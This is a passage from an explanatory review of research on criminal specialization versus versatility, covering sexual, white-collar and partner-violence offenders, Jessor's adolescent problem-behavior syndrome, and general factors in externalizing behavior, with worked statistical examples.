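The studies disagree partly because they counted different people. In the Canadian data, the share of specialists fell most steeply between two and five incidents, and Heiler and colleagues excluded everyone with fewer than five charges. Averages can also hide differences, because a few people with very long records can raise them. The median was seven charges for specialists and eight for generalists.

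The number of offenses can't be the whole explanation in either country. In Canada, 50% of people with two incidents were specialists. If that were entirely due to chance, then with three categories, between 6% and 13% of people with five incidents would have all five in a single category, depending on how common each category was. The actual figure was 20%, so some young people do seem to lean toward one kind of offense.

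If chance alone produced the specialists in Austria, nearly all of them would have had barely more than the minimum of five charges. They averaged 11, so many had long records within one cluster, although some of these records could come from a single event with many charges.

A person can also be versatile and specialized at the same time. *The Past Is Prologue* (DeLisi, Bunga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone with 40 arrests for ten kinds of offense, with 20 of those arrests for the same crime. In the paper's sample of serious delinquents in California, an earlier burglary raised the odds that the current offense was burglary by 148%. The equivalent increase was 294% for robbery and 1,467% for homicide.

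These increases are large partly because the crimes are rare. If 1% of delinquents without an earlier homicide were in custody for homicide, a 1,467% increase in the odds would mean that about 14% of those with an earlier homicide were in custody for homicide and the other 86% for something else.

### Specialization in the short term

An offender could specialize for months at a time and still have a varied record. If he commits twelve burglaries between January and June and sells drugs twelve times between July and December, he specializes in each half of the year but not over the whole year.

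Sullivan and colleagues looked for short-term specialization among 658 men in Nebraska prisons, who described their offenses over the two to three years before their arrest. Examining the offenses month by month, they found more specialization than earlier studies had. In *Local Life Circumstances and Offending Specialization/Versatility*, McGloin, Sullivan and colleagues add that this specialization decreases as the period studied gets longer.

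But the same result can appear without any specialization, because the diversity index tends to be lower for short records. If a man commits 24 offenses in a year, choosing each at random from ten equally common kinds, his expected score is 0.86 for the year but only 0.45 for a month with two offenses. Short-term studies that use the index therefore need a comparison with chance. Researchers could, for example, shuffle the dates of each man's offenses and check whether his real months are less varied than the shuffled ones.

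In *Aggregating to Versatility?*, McGloin, Sullivan and Piquero (2009) proposed that people favor certain crimes for a while, mostly because of the opportunities around them, and switch as their circumstances change. They tested this with latent transition analysis, the version of latent class analysis that tracks how people move between types, and found what they call modest support in self-reports from imprisoned felons. Short-term specialization is plausible, but the evidence for it in general is probably modest too, and the Nebraska figures may overstate how much offenders specialize.

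### Age and sex

Older offenders appear to be more specialized. In Austria, the share of specialists among people with at least five charges was 11% under age 20, 13% between 20 and 30, and 21% over 30. Tumminello and colleagues also found more specialization among older suspects in Stockholm.

Some of this may again reflect the number of offenses, because people offend less often as they age. Piquero, Sweeten and their coauthors found that diversity varied with age among Dutch offenders followed to age 72, but they used the diversity index, which is affected by the number of offenses. *Elaboration on Specialization in Crime* (2013) is less open to this objection because it uses the forward specialization coefficient, which measures repetition from one offense to the next. Among 3,652 high-risk young people with 54,175 arrests over 20 years, the coefficients were moderate and rose modestly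 with age in the youngest group.

Whether offenders specialize may also depend on the age at which they start. In the Canadian group born in 1987, specialization became less common as the age at the first recorded incident rose from about 9 to 13, and then more common up to 17. The pattern remained when Statistics Canada compared people with the same number of incidents. Based on earlier research, Statistics Canada had expected the rise after 13 but not the fall before it, and it advises caution because few children had records at the youngest ages.

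Women are more often specialists than men. In Austria, 26% of women with at least five charges were specialists, compared with 16% of men. In Stockholm, women were especially prone to specialize in fraud-related crimes. The Austrian minimum of five charges excludes the shortest records, where specialization by chance is most common, but men's and women's records may still differ in length. Heiler and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charges, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain after adjustment.

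## Which kinds of offender do specialize?

People who commit sexual crimes against children come closest to being specialists. People who commit sexual crimes against adults, white-collar crimes or violence against a partner mostly have mixed records. There is some evidence that these groups also lean toward their own kind of crime, though the evidence is weakest for partner violence.

Both can be true because specialization has an absolute and a relative sense. A group is specialized in absolute terms if most of its offenses are of one kind. It is specialized in relative terms if its members are more likely than other offenders to commit that kind of offense, even if they seldom do.

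### Sexual offenders

*The Criminal Activity of Sexual Offenders in Adulthood* (Lussier, 2005) reviews a study of prisoners whom 15 American states released in 1994. Within three years, police had rearrested 43% of the 9,691 sexual offenders, but only about 5% for another sexual crime, so in absolute terms they were not specialists. They were still about four times as likely to be arrested for a sexual crime as the 262,420 other prisoners, of whom about 1% were (the ratio is based on unrounded figures).

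The gap is wider among prisoners who were rearrested. The other prisoners were more likely than the sexual offenders to be rearrested overall (68% were), but less likely to be rearrested for a sexual crime. A rearrested sexual offender was therefore about six times as likely as another rearrested prisoner to have a new arrest for a sexual crime.

Although the sexual offenders were more likely to commit new sexual crimes, the other prisoners accounted for 87% of such crimes in the group because they outnumbered the sexual offenders by 27 to 1.

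Miethe, Olson and Mitchell (2006), in *Specialization and persistence in the arrest histories of sex offenders*, studied about 10,000 sexual offenders released from prison in 1994, probably much the same people. They concluded that specialization was low in both absolute and relative terms. They were comparing how far sexual offenders and other offenders each stick to their own crimes, so their conclusion doesn't contradict the fourfold difference.

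By that standard sexual offenders look versatile. Another study of the 1994 releases found that police rearrested 2% of rapists for rape within three years, compared with 13% of robbers for robbery, 23% of burglars for burglary and 41% of drug offenders for drug crimes. But drug arrests are so common that many released prisoners will have one whatever they were in prison for, while rape arrests are so rare that even a strong leaning toward rape produces few of them. The 2% is a good guide to how often a released rapist will be arrested for rape again, but comparing that rate with the rate of rape arrests among other released prisoners better shows whether his past crime helps predict it.

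Two studies of rape that Lussier cites found low forward specialization coefficients, 0.09 and 0.18. Stander and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.45 for sexual crimes as a whole among English prisoners. Lussier suggests that the legal definition of rape selects the more violent offenders, who tend to have more varied records. The English figure fell with each successive conviction, apparently because the most specialized men stopped early, but it rose among the most persistent men.

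### Offenders against children and offenders against adults

The results become clearer when researchers separate offenders by type of victim. The figures below are from Lussier's review. Each of the first three rows is an average of about ten studies, and the last two rows come from one sample of prisoners.

| | Offenders against women | Offenders against children |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record of property crime | 47% | 42% |
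| Earlier record of violent crime | 27% | 18% |
| Earlier record of sexual crime | 14% | 24% |
| Sexual crimes as a share of all their crimes | 17% | 45% |
| People whose crimes were at least half sexual | 4% | 41% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the contrast. Everyone in that sample was in prison for a sexual crime, and that crime presumably counts toward the share. For a man with only one sexual conviction, the share is 17% if he has six convictions in total and 50% if he has two. Offenders against children have shorter records, which explains part of their higher share.

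The rows on earlier records avoid this problem because they leave out the current offense. They still show that offenders against children had fewer property and violent crimes but more sexual ones. These are averages, though, and the share of offenders against children with an earlier sexual crime ranged from 11% to 53% across studies.

Long-term studies of sexual reoffending show the same pattern. Over four to five years, 19% of offenders against women and 13% of offenders against children committed another sexual crime. In a sample of especially repetitive or aggressive offenders followed for up to 25 years, the estimates were 39% and 52%, respectively. The risk declined gradually with age for offenders against women but stayed steady until the late forties for offenders against children.

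A specific motive could explain this persistence. Lussier describes an analysis of 388 convicted sexual offenders. Among those who offended against women, a general factor accounted for property, violent and sexual crime, so those who committed more of one kind tended to commit more of the others. Among those who offended against children, the frequency of sexual crime did not fit the general factor, and Lussier links that frequency to deviant sexual preferences.

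Rape, by contrast, seems to be committed largely by frequent offenders. In the two Philadelphia birth cohorts, the roughly 7% of boys with five or more arrests accounted for over 70% of the arrests for rape.

Reconviction rates differ among offenders against children, however. Another review that Lussier cites estimated that courts reconvicted 35% of men who had offended against boys for another sexual crime, 18% of those who had offended against girls, and 8% of those who had offended against children in their own family. The last rate may be low because a conviction can end the offender's access to the children, or because relatives are less willing to report a second offense, so it doesn't rule out access to victims as the main cause of repetition.

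The Canadian study *Measurement Matters* assessed specialization using a threshold for counting someone as a specialist, an average percentage of specialization, and the diversity index, and the answer depended on the measure. The results gave some support for treating offenders against children as a distinct group, but all the groups were more versatile than specialized.

Police records miss many sexual crimes. Lussier notes that victims may report them less often, that arrests can come long after the offense, especially when the victim was a child, and that plea bargains lead to some sexual crimes being recorded as non-sexual ones. Suppose a man commits four sexual crimes and four thefts, and police record one of the sexual crimes and two of the thefts. Sexual crimes then make up a third of his recorded crimes, though they are half of the crimes he committed.

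Missing records would make sexual offenders seem less specialized than they are. They matter less for the comparison with other prisoners, because they lower the sexual rearrest rate in both groups. Police may also watch known sexual offenders more closely, which would make them seem more specialized compared with other prisoners. Interviews with offenders could reveal more of the missing crimes, and the few such studies that Lussier found also show diverse offending. Lussier and Cale (2013), in *Beyond Sexual Recidivism*, argue that counting only new sexual crimes gives a distorted view of what these offenders do.

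### White-collar offenders

Many white-collar criminals are arrested more than once, although researchers and judges have often assumed that they offend once and never return to court. In *White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers*, Weisburd, Waring and Chayet (1993) used FBI arrest records through 1990 to study 993 people whom American federal courts had convicted between 1976 and 1978 of crimes including bribery, bank embezzlement, tax fraud, securities fraud and price-fixing. They found that 48% had at least one other arrest, before or after the conviction.

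The table shows what those other arrests were for. The total number of arrests includes the one for the white-collar crime that put the person in the study.

| Total arrests | People | Another white-collar crime | Violent crime | Drug crime | Other crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 155 | 34% | 11% | 5% | 49% |
| 3 to 5 | 166 | 49% | 22% | 10% | 81% |
| 6 or more | 159 | 74% | 40% | 35% | 94% |

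(Weisburd and colleagues write that people with six or more arrests were more likely than not to have one for violence, but their own counts give 40%.)

The people with two arrests are the most informative, because each has exactly one other arrest and the length of the record cannot affect the comparison. About two-thirds of those other arrests were not for white-collar crime, so the group was versatile in absolute terms. But a third is a large share for one kind of crime. In Austria, for example, economic crimes made up only 16% of all charges, although the Austrian category is not quite the same. White-collar offenders therefore seem to lean toward white-collar crime in relative terms.

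However, an earlier paper from the project, also called *White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers*, reports no evidence that these offenders specialize in specific types of white-collar crime. Someone who has committed mail fraud may be more likely than other offenders to commit another economic crime, but not especially likely to commit mail fraud again.

Gottfredson and Hirschi's self-control theory predicts that white-collar offenders are as versatile and as prone to other deviance as street criminals. Benson and Moore (1992), in *Are White-collar and Common Offenders the Same?*, tested this prediction using probation officers' presentence reports from eight federal courts. Some white-collar offenders were about as involved in crime and deviance as typical street criminals, but a large majority were not. Benson and Moore conclude that Gottfredson and Hirschi were wrong to dismiss motives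 as causes.

Weisburd and colleagues found a similar split. Probation officers reported drug problems for 26% of people with six or more arrests, but for 6% of those with a single arrest. In the single-arrest group, 55% owned their homes and 63% had worked steadily for the previous five years. The researchers call many of this group crisis responders, who broke the law under financial or personal pressure. One was a bank teller who embezzled $1,200 when she faced eviction. They call others opportunity takers, who acted when an unusual chance came up. These people can't be classed as specialists or generalists, because they have no second offense to compare with the first.

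Part of the disagreement is about which crimes count as white-collar. In *On the Causes of “White‐Collar” Crime* (1989), Steffensmeier objected to Hirschi and Gottfredson's use of fraud and forgery arrests because the typical person arrested for these offenses had not committed a job-related crime. Hirschi and Gottfredson replied in *Significance of White-Collar Crime for a General Theory of Crime* (1989) that nobody had shown the concept of white-collar crime to have any scientific value.

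The federal sample partly supports Steffensmeier's distinction. Nearly all the people convicted of price-fixing, securities fraud or bank embezzlement had used their occupation to commit the crime, and 8%, 25% and 22% of them, respectively, had an earlier conviction. About half of those convicted of credit fraud, false claims or mail fraud had used their occupation, and 41 to 46% had an earlier conviction. Bribery doesn't fit the pattern, because only 18% of those convicted had used their occupation and only 18% had an earlier conviction.

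Access through work can explain why someone embezzles instead of robbing a shop, but it doesn't explain very well why someone would embezzle repeatedly. A bank teller who loses her job after a conviction can no longer embezzle from a bank. Criminal history could also affect access, since employers may refuse to hire people with criminal records, which would leave people with few earlier crimes in the jobs where embezzlement is possible.

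Under-recording may be a larger problem for these offenders than for street criminals. Weisburd and colleagues point out that a fraud lasting several years may lead to only one arrest, and that prosecutors may bring a civil case instead, with no arrest. Someone who fixes prices every month for five years is a specialist by ordinary standards, but his record may show a single offense.

Other gaps in the records would have the opposite effect, making repeat offending seem more common than it was. The researchers could not obtain FBI records for about 30% of the original sample, and people with few earlier arrests were more likely to be missing.

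### Partner violence

Programs for people who are violent toward their partners usually treat this violence as separate from other crime. Tanskanen and Aaltonen (2022) examined this idea in *Social correlates of specialized versus versatile offending patterns in intimate partner violence*, using Finnish police records. They studied 19,030 people whom police suspected of offenses, mostly assaults, against a current or former partner between 2015 and 2019. They also collected up to five years of each person's other suspected offenses, excluding any from the same case as a partner offense.

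Police had suspected 63% of these people of at least one offense unconnected with a partner (67% of the men and 48% of the women). The averages add up to about 1.7 partner offenses and 8.2 others per person, so roughly five in six recorded offenses were unconnected with a partner. People with long records raise the second average considerably, since 37% of the group had no other offenses.

The researchers then used two of the methods that Sullivan and colleagues had compared on juvenile inmates. In the item-response model, people's leaning toward partner offenses varied more than chance would predict (variance 1.04), but their overall level of offending varied somewhat more (1.38). Latent class analysis grouped people by whether they had committed each of seven kinds of offense outside the relationship. It placed 57% in a class of "specialists" and 8% in a class of high-level generalists,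 who averaged 5.4 of the seven kinds. The rest fell in between.

One method therefore suggests that general offending matters more, while the other classifies most people as specialists. The difference comes partly from how the second method defines a specialist. It does not consider how many partner offenses someone has committed, so a person whose only offense is a single partner assault counts as a specialist. The probabilities for each kind of offense suggest that about 38% of the "specialists" had also committed at least one other kind, most often a traffic offense.

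People with more partner assaults were more likely to be in one of the generalist classes. People who often assault their partners therefore also seem to commit more crimes of other kinds, which is hard to explain if partner violence has entirely separate causes.

In the Finnish study of partner offenders, specialization in partner violence was more common among women and among people who were older, married, better educated or better paid, or who had an immigrant background. The study cannot show whether partner offenders are more likely than other offenders to attack a partner, because it has no comparison group of people who committed only other crimes.

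Most of these characteristics also predicted less offending overall. This overlap may partly reflect the sample, which included only people who had committed at least one partner offense. They differed mainly in how many other crimes they had committed, so anything that reduces crime in general, such as being older, would make a person look more specialized in partner violence.

One proposal is that women who attack a partner are often defending themselves, which could partly explain why they commit few other crimes. But women were more specialized than men even after Tanskanen and Aaltonen accounted for whether the person was a recorded victim of partner violence. When they analyzed women separately, they found no significant link between specialization and being a recorded victim. These findings weaken the self-defense explanation but don't rule it out, because many attacks never reach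 the police.

Another proposed explanation is opportunity. People who spend most of their time at home have fewer chances to steal or fight with strangers, but they still have chances to be violent toward a partner they live with. This could explain why the older and better-off offenders had mixed records less often.

Even complete overlap between partner abuse and general crime would not prove that they have the same causes. Tanskanen and Aaltonen make this point, citing a 2000 comparison of the two by Terrie Moffitt and colleagues. Every partner abuser might also steal, for example, but steal because he needs money and attack his partner out of jealousy.

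Finally, the records may create some of the differences. Police may record the crimes of poorer people more completely than those of richer people. If a well-paid man's drug use and drunk driving go unnoticed but his partner calls the police when he hits her, he will look like a specialist in partner violence.

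## Do adolescents' problem behaviors form a single syndrome?

Teenagers who often get drunk are also more likely than their classmates to smoke marijuana, shoplift and have sex early. Researchers learn this from questionnaires, because most of these acts never reach the police and some aren't crimes. Psychologists disagree about whether the behaviors make up a syndrome, meaning a set with a common cause. The evidence points to an influence they all share, but each behavior also has lasting influences of its own, which seem to matter about as much.

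### Problem behavior theory

The idea of a syndrome comes mainly from the psychologists Richard and Shirley Jessor. Jessor and Jessor (1977) surveyed the same high school and college students in a small university city once a year for four years. They define problem behavior as anything that conventional society disapproves of and usually tries to control. This includes theft at any age, as well as drinking and sex, which count mostly because the person is young.

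The Jessors' theory divides the influences on a student into three systems. The personality system contains values and attitudes, such as how much the student wants independence compared with good grades, or how tolerant they are of rule-breaking. The perceived environment is the student's view of parents and friends, including whether those friends drink or use drugs. The behavior system contains the problem behaviors and conventional ones such as churchgoing and schoolwork. Within each system, some influences push a student toward problem behavior and others restrain them. The Jessors call the balance between these influences "proneness".

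They describe the student prone to problem behavior as unconventional. Such a student values independence, has little interest in school or church, is critical of society, and tolerates rule-breaking. None of these attitudes is specific to alcohol or theft, so a student who has them should be more likely to break several kinds of rules.

The theory predicted problem behavior well among high school students. Personality measures had a multiple correlation above 0.50 with an index of several problem behaviors, and measures of the perceived environment had one close to 0.70. The environment measures did better mostly because some of their questions were close to the behavior itself, such as whether a student's friends set an example of it. Students who smoke marijuana tend to have friends who smoke it, whether the smoking or the friendships came first, so the 0.70 correlation is weaker evidence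 about causes than its size suggests.

Political activism, which the Jessors had included as a problem behavior, mostly didn't cluster with the others. The clustering was also much weaker among college students. The Jessors suggest that the theory had weaker results in college because drinking, drugs and sex are more common and accepted at that age, and so depart less from the norm.

### One factor behind four behaviors

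Positive correlations alone don't show that a single influence produces them. Donovan and Jessor (1985), in *Structure of problem behavior in adolescence and young adulthood*, used a factor model as a stricter test for such an influence.

The model gives each behavior a loading, its correlation with an unseen common factor. If the factor alone explains why two behaviors go together, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. A computer finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once. Four behaviors have six correlations but only four loadings, so even the best loadings may not reproduce all six. If the predicted correlations differ from the real ones by more than chance would explain, the researcher concludes that one factor isn't enough.

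The table shows the test for 102 high school boys in 1972. The loadings were 0.46 for drunkenness, 0.60 for marijuana, 0.41 for sexual experience and 0.89 for "general deviance", a 26-question scale that covers shoplifting, vandalism, lying, truancy, fighting and defying parents.

| Pair of behaviors | Real correlation | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Drunkenness and marijuana | 0.25 | 0.28 |
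| Drunkenness and sex | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Drunkenness and general deviance | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Marijuana and sex | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marijuana and general deviance | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Sex and general deviance | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The match is close, and chance could easily produce errors of this size in a group of 102. Donovan and Jessor ran the test on high school and college students in two years, on the same people in their twenties and around thirty, and on eleventh and twelfth graders from a 1978 national survey. One factor was enough in 23 of 24 analyses. Donovan, Jessor and Costa later replicated the result in *Syndrome of problem behavior in adolescence* (1988). Vingilis and Adlaf also concluded, in *The structure of problem behaviour among Ontario high school students*, that drinking, drug use, risky driving and delinquency are linked strongly enough to suggest a syndrome.

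The test is not very demanding, though, because most of the groups had between 84 and 156 people, and a wrong model can pass in a group that small. Donovan and Jessor had complete answers from 2,652 students in the national survey but tested the model on random tenths of each sex, because in a large sample even trivial errors can lead to a model being rejected. The model's errors do seem to have been small. The test statistic averaged 6.1 across the eight subsamples, and it would have averaged about 5 if one factor had been exactly right.

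A more serious difficulty is that the factor was not the same from group to group, as the loadings show.

| Group | Drunkenness | Marijuana | Sex | General deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school boys, 1971 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| The same boys, 1972 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| College men, 1973 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| College women, 1973 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Among the high school boys, drunkenness contributed most to the factor in one year and general deviance contributed most in the next. Sexual behavior was unrelated to the factor among college men but was its main component among college women. Loadings from about a hundred people are imprecise, so some of these differences are noise. But the model's fit in every group doesn't show that they all have the same syndrome.

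Donovan and Jessor interpret the factor as unconventionality. An index of conventional attitudes and surroundings supports this, since it loaded strongly in the opposite direction in all 12 analyses that included it. But when they added churchgoing and school grades to the national data as measures of conventional behavior, a single factor no longer fit three of the four groups of boys and one of the four groups of girls. For boys at least, conventional behavior may be a separate dimension rather than the opposite end of problem behavior.

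They also accept that a factor analysis can only suggest a cause. These behaviors may occur together, for example, because teenagers learned them together, or because alcohol, marijuana and sex are all available at the same unsupervised party.

### How much do the behaviors share?

In the national survey, the average correlation between two problem behaviors was 0.42 for boys and 0.48 for girls. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one behavior that the other accounts for, here 18% for boys and 23% for girls. Among the Colorado high school students in 1972, the averages were lower, at 0.34 for boys and 0.23 for girls, or 12% and 5% of the variance.

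An average correlation of 0.42 is still useful for prediction. If 20% of students smoke, 20% shoplift, and the correlation between the two is 0.42, then 54% of smokers shoplift, compared with 12% of nonsmokers.

The common factor accounts for more of the variance in each behavior than any other single behavior does. If every behavior has a loading of 0.65 on the factor, any two of them correlate at 0.42 and share 18% of their variance, but each shares 42% with the factor. This is why the factor could explain between 34% and 52% of the variance in Donovan and Jessor's national subsamples, although the behaviors were only moderately correlated. Even so, half or more of the variance in a typical behavior was unrelated to the factor.

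The rest of the variation could be measurement error and passing circumstances, in which case the factor would be the only lasting influence. It could also be something stable about the person that affects one behavior and not the others.

### Lasting influences on each behavior

Researchers can separate these possibilities by questioning the same people more than once. In *The Generality of Deviance in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Osgood, Johnston and colleagues (1988) followed a nationally representative sample of American high school seniors for four years after high school. The students reported on heavy drinking, marijuana use, other illegal drug use, dangerous driving and other crimes.

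Suppose, for example, that theft and drinking each have a loading of 0.6 on a general tendency that never changes. The tendency then produces a correlation of 0.36 between them. If it is the only lasting influence, the correlation between theft at 18 and theft at 22 should also be 0.36. If that correlation is 0.72 instead, something else that lasts must be affecting theft in particular.

Osgood and his coauthors found something like the second case. A fairly stable general involvement in deviance accounted for almost all of the association between different behaviors. It did not account for the persistence of each behavior, which required influences specific to that behavior that were just as important and stable. The only significant influence of one behavior on another was that of marijuana use on later use of other drugs.

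This finding helps explain much of the disagreement about the syndrome. The general tendency explains almost entirely why drinkers also steal, but it explains about half of why a particular student keeps drinking year after year. The result also fits later work by Osgood and Schreck, who found that some teenagers lean toward violence and continue to do so for years.

Other studies have rejected a single factor outright, though most of them found that the separate factors were related.

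- Zhang, Welte and Wieczorek (2002), in *Underlying Common Factors of Adolescent Problem Behaviors*, studied 625 young men aged 16 to 19 in the Buffalo area. Separate factors for drinking, drug use and delinquency fit better than a single factor in both rounds of the survey, but the three were highly correlated.
- White, Farrell and colleagues (2000), in *The Structure of Self-reported Aggression, Drug Use, and Delinquent Behaviors*, found separate factors for those three behaviors among 2,883 urban and rural middle school students, with a broader problem behavior factor above them.
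- Basen-Engquist, Edmundson and Parcel, in *Structure of health risk behavior among high school students*, used multidimensional scaling, which places behaviors on a map so that those the same students report lie close together. If there were one syndrome, a single line should be enough. For 5,537 students, the best map needed four dimensions.

These studies disagree with Donovan and Jessor partly because they measured behavior differently. Donovan and Jessor added up all the answers about stealing, fighting and lying to get one score. A factor needs several measures that go together, so their model couldn't detect a separate delinquency factor. Studies that enter several measures of each kind of behavior can find separate factors if they exist. Basen-Engquist and her coauthors also looked at a wider range of health risks, which is more likely to need several dimensions.

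The age range of a sample also affects how strongly problem behaviors cluster. According to the Jessors, teenagers normally become more prone to problem behavior as they grow up, so in a survey that mixes young and old teenagers, the behaviors will go together partly because older students do more of all of them. *Modeling problem behaviors in a nationally representative sample of adolescents* (2016) reports that a single factor underlies alcohol use, drug use and other problem behaviors among 6,062 people aged 12 to 19. That range is wide enough for age to account for some of the clustering.

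Grouping students instead of behaviors gives similarly mixed results. *Adolescent risk behavior subgroups* uses latent class analysis to identify four groups of students. One abstained from risky behavior, one experimented with it, and two were heavily involved but in somewhat different kinds of behavior. A single scale from low to high involvement would not capture that difference.

### The fall in risky behavior since about 2000

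Many of these behaviors declined together in rich countries around the turn of the century. These declines give researchers another way to examine the syndrome, since a population-wide change in one behavior may show whether the others depend on it.

*The great decline in adolescent risk behaviours* (Ball, Grucza and colleagues, 2023) reviews trends in smoking, drinking, cannabis use, early sex and youth crime in Australia, England, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. It considers three possible explanations for the declines: they had a common cause, they had separate causes that happened to coincide, or a decline in one behavior brought down the others.

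The evidence supported a common cause for the declines in adolescents' problem behaviors, and the best candidate was that teenagers were spending less unsupervised time with friends in person. There were also causes specific to smoking, such as stricter tobacco policy, and to drinking, such as stricter parents. The evidence that less smoking and drinking reduced other problem behaviors was inconclusive.

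They propose a change in opportunity as the common cause. A teenager who stays home on Saturday night has fewer chances to drink, fight or have sex, whatever his attitudes. These behaviors can therefore decline together even if teenagers' personalities, as the Jessors described them, have not become more conventional.

Tobacco control resembles the imaginary experiment in which someone prevents a hundred people from doing A. If less smoking reduced other misconduct, that would be a case of spillover. But we can't tell from the history whether it did, because adolescents were also spending less unsupervised time with friends in those years, which would have reduced other misconduct anyway.

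## Is there a general factor in adult antisocial behavior and in misconduct at work?

Psychologists have found a broad factor in both adult antisocial behavior and misconduct at work, though it does not account for many of the differences between people. The evidence is stronger for crime, drug use and related mental disorders than for misconduct at work. The factor does not explain why the behaviors go together in either field.

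### The externalizing spectrum

Researchers use "externalizing" for the dimension that joins antisocial conduct, substance misuse, impulsivity and aggression. The term comes from the psychologist Thomas Achenbach's work on children and adolescents in psychiatric care, described in *Exploring the psychometric properties of the externalizing spectrum inventory-brief form*. Achenbach found two main groups of symptoms, internalizing (depression and anxiety) and externalizing (aggression, disobedience, rule-breaking and deceit).

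The externalizing diagnoses in adults include attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, substance use disorders and antisocial personality disorder, a lasting disregard for other people's rights. These diagnoses occur together far more than they would by chance, often in people who had conduct disorder as children. Part of the overlap comes from the definitions, because a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder requires signs of conduct disorder before age 15. Alcohol dependence is defined without reference to either disorder, so its overlap with them is more informative.

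In 2002, the psychologist Robert Krueger and his colleagues proposed that one broad factor links these problems and more specific factors make them differ. Their model fit what 1,048 seventeen-year-old twins and their mothers reported. Twin studies attribute most of the variation in the broad factor to inherited differences. However, a score that adds up many genetic variants is only weakly associated with conduct problems. *Associations Between a Genetic Liability Toward Externalizing and Behavioral Outcomes* reports associations between 0.07 and 0.15 from middle childhood to late adolescence.

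Krueger, Markon and colleagues (2007), in *Linking Antisocial Behavior, Substance Use, and Personality*, extended the idea to 1,787 adults. After three rounds of questioning, they had 415 questions on 23 narrow scales, ranging from theft and physical aggression to boredom and marijuana use. All the scales are related to a broad factor that reflects weak restraint. Some also share a factor for callous aggression or one for substance misuse.

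The researchers had deliberately chosen people from across the whole externalizing range, which helps in building a questionnaire but makes the behaviors look more closely linked than they are in the general population. The same thing happened in the invented population of a hundred people, where combining a high-risk group with a low-risk one was enough to make two otherwise unrelated acts correlate.

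### A broad factor above narrower ones

Krueger's models are hierarchical, with a broad factor above several narrower ones. Suppose a questionnaire covers three kinds of theft, three of violence and three of drug use. Each of the nine acts loads 0.8 on its own factor (theft, violence or drug use), and each of those three factors loads 0.7 on a broad factor.

As in Donovan and Jessor's model, the predicted correlation between two acts is the product of the loadings that connect them. Two kinds of theft should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A theft and a violent act connect only through the broad factor, so they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.31. The table shows how the variation in a single act divides.

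| Source of the variation in one act | Share |
|---|---|
| Broad factor | 31% |
| The rest of the factor for its kind (theft, violence or drug use) | 33% |
| Influences on that act alone, and measurement error | 36% |

So a broad factor can connect every act in the questionnaire and still account for less than a third of the variation in each.

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) applies the same approach to mental disorders generally. Its supporters want an alternative to conventional diagnoses. According to *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program*, these diagnoses often overlap and can group together people with quite different symptoms. HiTOP instead describes the severity of a person's problems on many dimensions. According to *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*, these dimensions run from individual symptoms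 at the bottom, through six broad spectra, to very general dimensions at the top.

Two of the six spectra are externalizing. The disinhibited spectrum covers poor impulse control, including substance misuse, and the antagonistic spectrum covers hostility and exploitation, as in narcissistic personality disorder. Antisocial personality disorder belongs partly to both. Disinhibition and antagonism often go together, but a person can have either without the other, for example by being reckless but not cruel.

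HiTOP's top level is a placeholder for whatever all mental disorders have in common. In 2014, the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and his colleagues proposed that a single factor, which they called p, underlies depression, addiction, psychosis and antisocial behavior. If they are right, some of the correlation between theft and drug use comes from a general proneness to mental disorder. People who steal and use drugs would then also be more likely than others to be depressed, which no theory of antisocial behavior alone would predict.

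### What stays specific

Some traits are related to only part of the externalizing spectrum. In the IMAGEN project, which followed European adolescents, disinhibition at age 14 or 16 was associated with conduct disorder, attention problems, alcohol problems and having tried an illegal drug. Callousness, a lack of concern for other people's feelings, was related mainly to conduct disorder, so callous teenagers were more likely to hurt people or break rules but not especially likely to drink heavily.

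Different psychopathic traits may also lead people to different substances. *Psychopathy Facets Differentially Predict Drug- and Alcohol-Related Problems Following Violent Injury* reports on adults in the six months after a violent injury. Among the groups of traits that make up psychopathy, those involving shallow or missing emotion predicted more severe drug use, while the antisocial ones predicted more severe alcohol use. Both associations held after the researchers accounted for earlier drug and alcohol use. But people recovering from violent injuries are an unusual group, and the result needs repeating in others.

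The broad dimensions appear to last from adolescence to adulthood, but two dimensions may be too few. In *Development and Comparability of Internalizing and Externalizing Symptom Spectra*, a recent general-population study, a model with only internalizing and externalizing factors fit adolescents' answers poorly, and a four-factor model fit better. The researchers could still measure broad dimensions reliably into young adulthood, even with different questionnaires.

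### Does the broad factor have a single cause?

A model with a broad factor can fit well even when no single cause affects all the behaviors. Suppose there are a hundred small, unrelated influences, and each of ten behaviors depends on a random fifty of them. Any two behaviors will share about 25 influences and correlate at about 0.5. One factor will fit these correlations closely, although probably none of the influences affects all ten behaviors. Spillover from one behavior to another could also produce a broad factor, for example if drinking led to fights and drug debts led to theft.

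A model with a broad factor is also sometimes guaranteed to fit well. Three narrow factors have three correlations among them, and a broad factor above them has three loadings, so it can usually reproduce the correlations exactly. The match is then no evidence that the broad factor exists. For instance, if the correlations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, loadings of 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58 will reproduce them.

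Bifactor models, which researchers have often used for externalizing, have a similar problem. In these models, each behavior loads directly on both the broad factor and a narrow one. For the nine acts above, a bifactor model has 18 loadings to estimate, compared with 12 in the hierarchical model. *Fractionation of impulsive and compulsive trans-diagnostic phenotypes* illustrates this problem.

In a study of 654 young adults, a bifactor model with a general "disinhibition" factor fit their answers about 33 problem behaviors better than three rival models did. But the researchers point out that bifactor models tend to fit better simply because they have more parameters.

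According to *Pinpointing change in virtual reality assisted treatment for violent offenders*, researchers could not confirm the factor structure of a shorter version of Krueger's questionnaire in a Dutch sample. The fit of that structure was also unclear among Swedish forensic patients, although their scores related to outside measures as expected.

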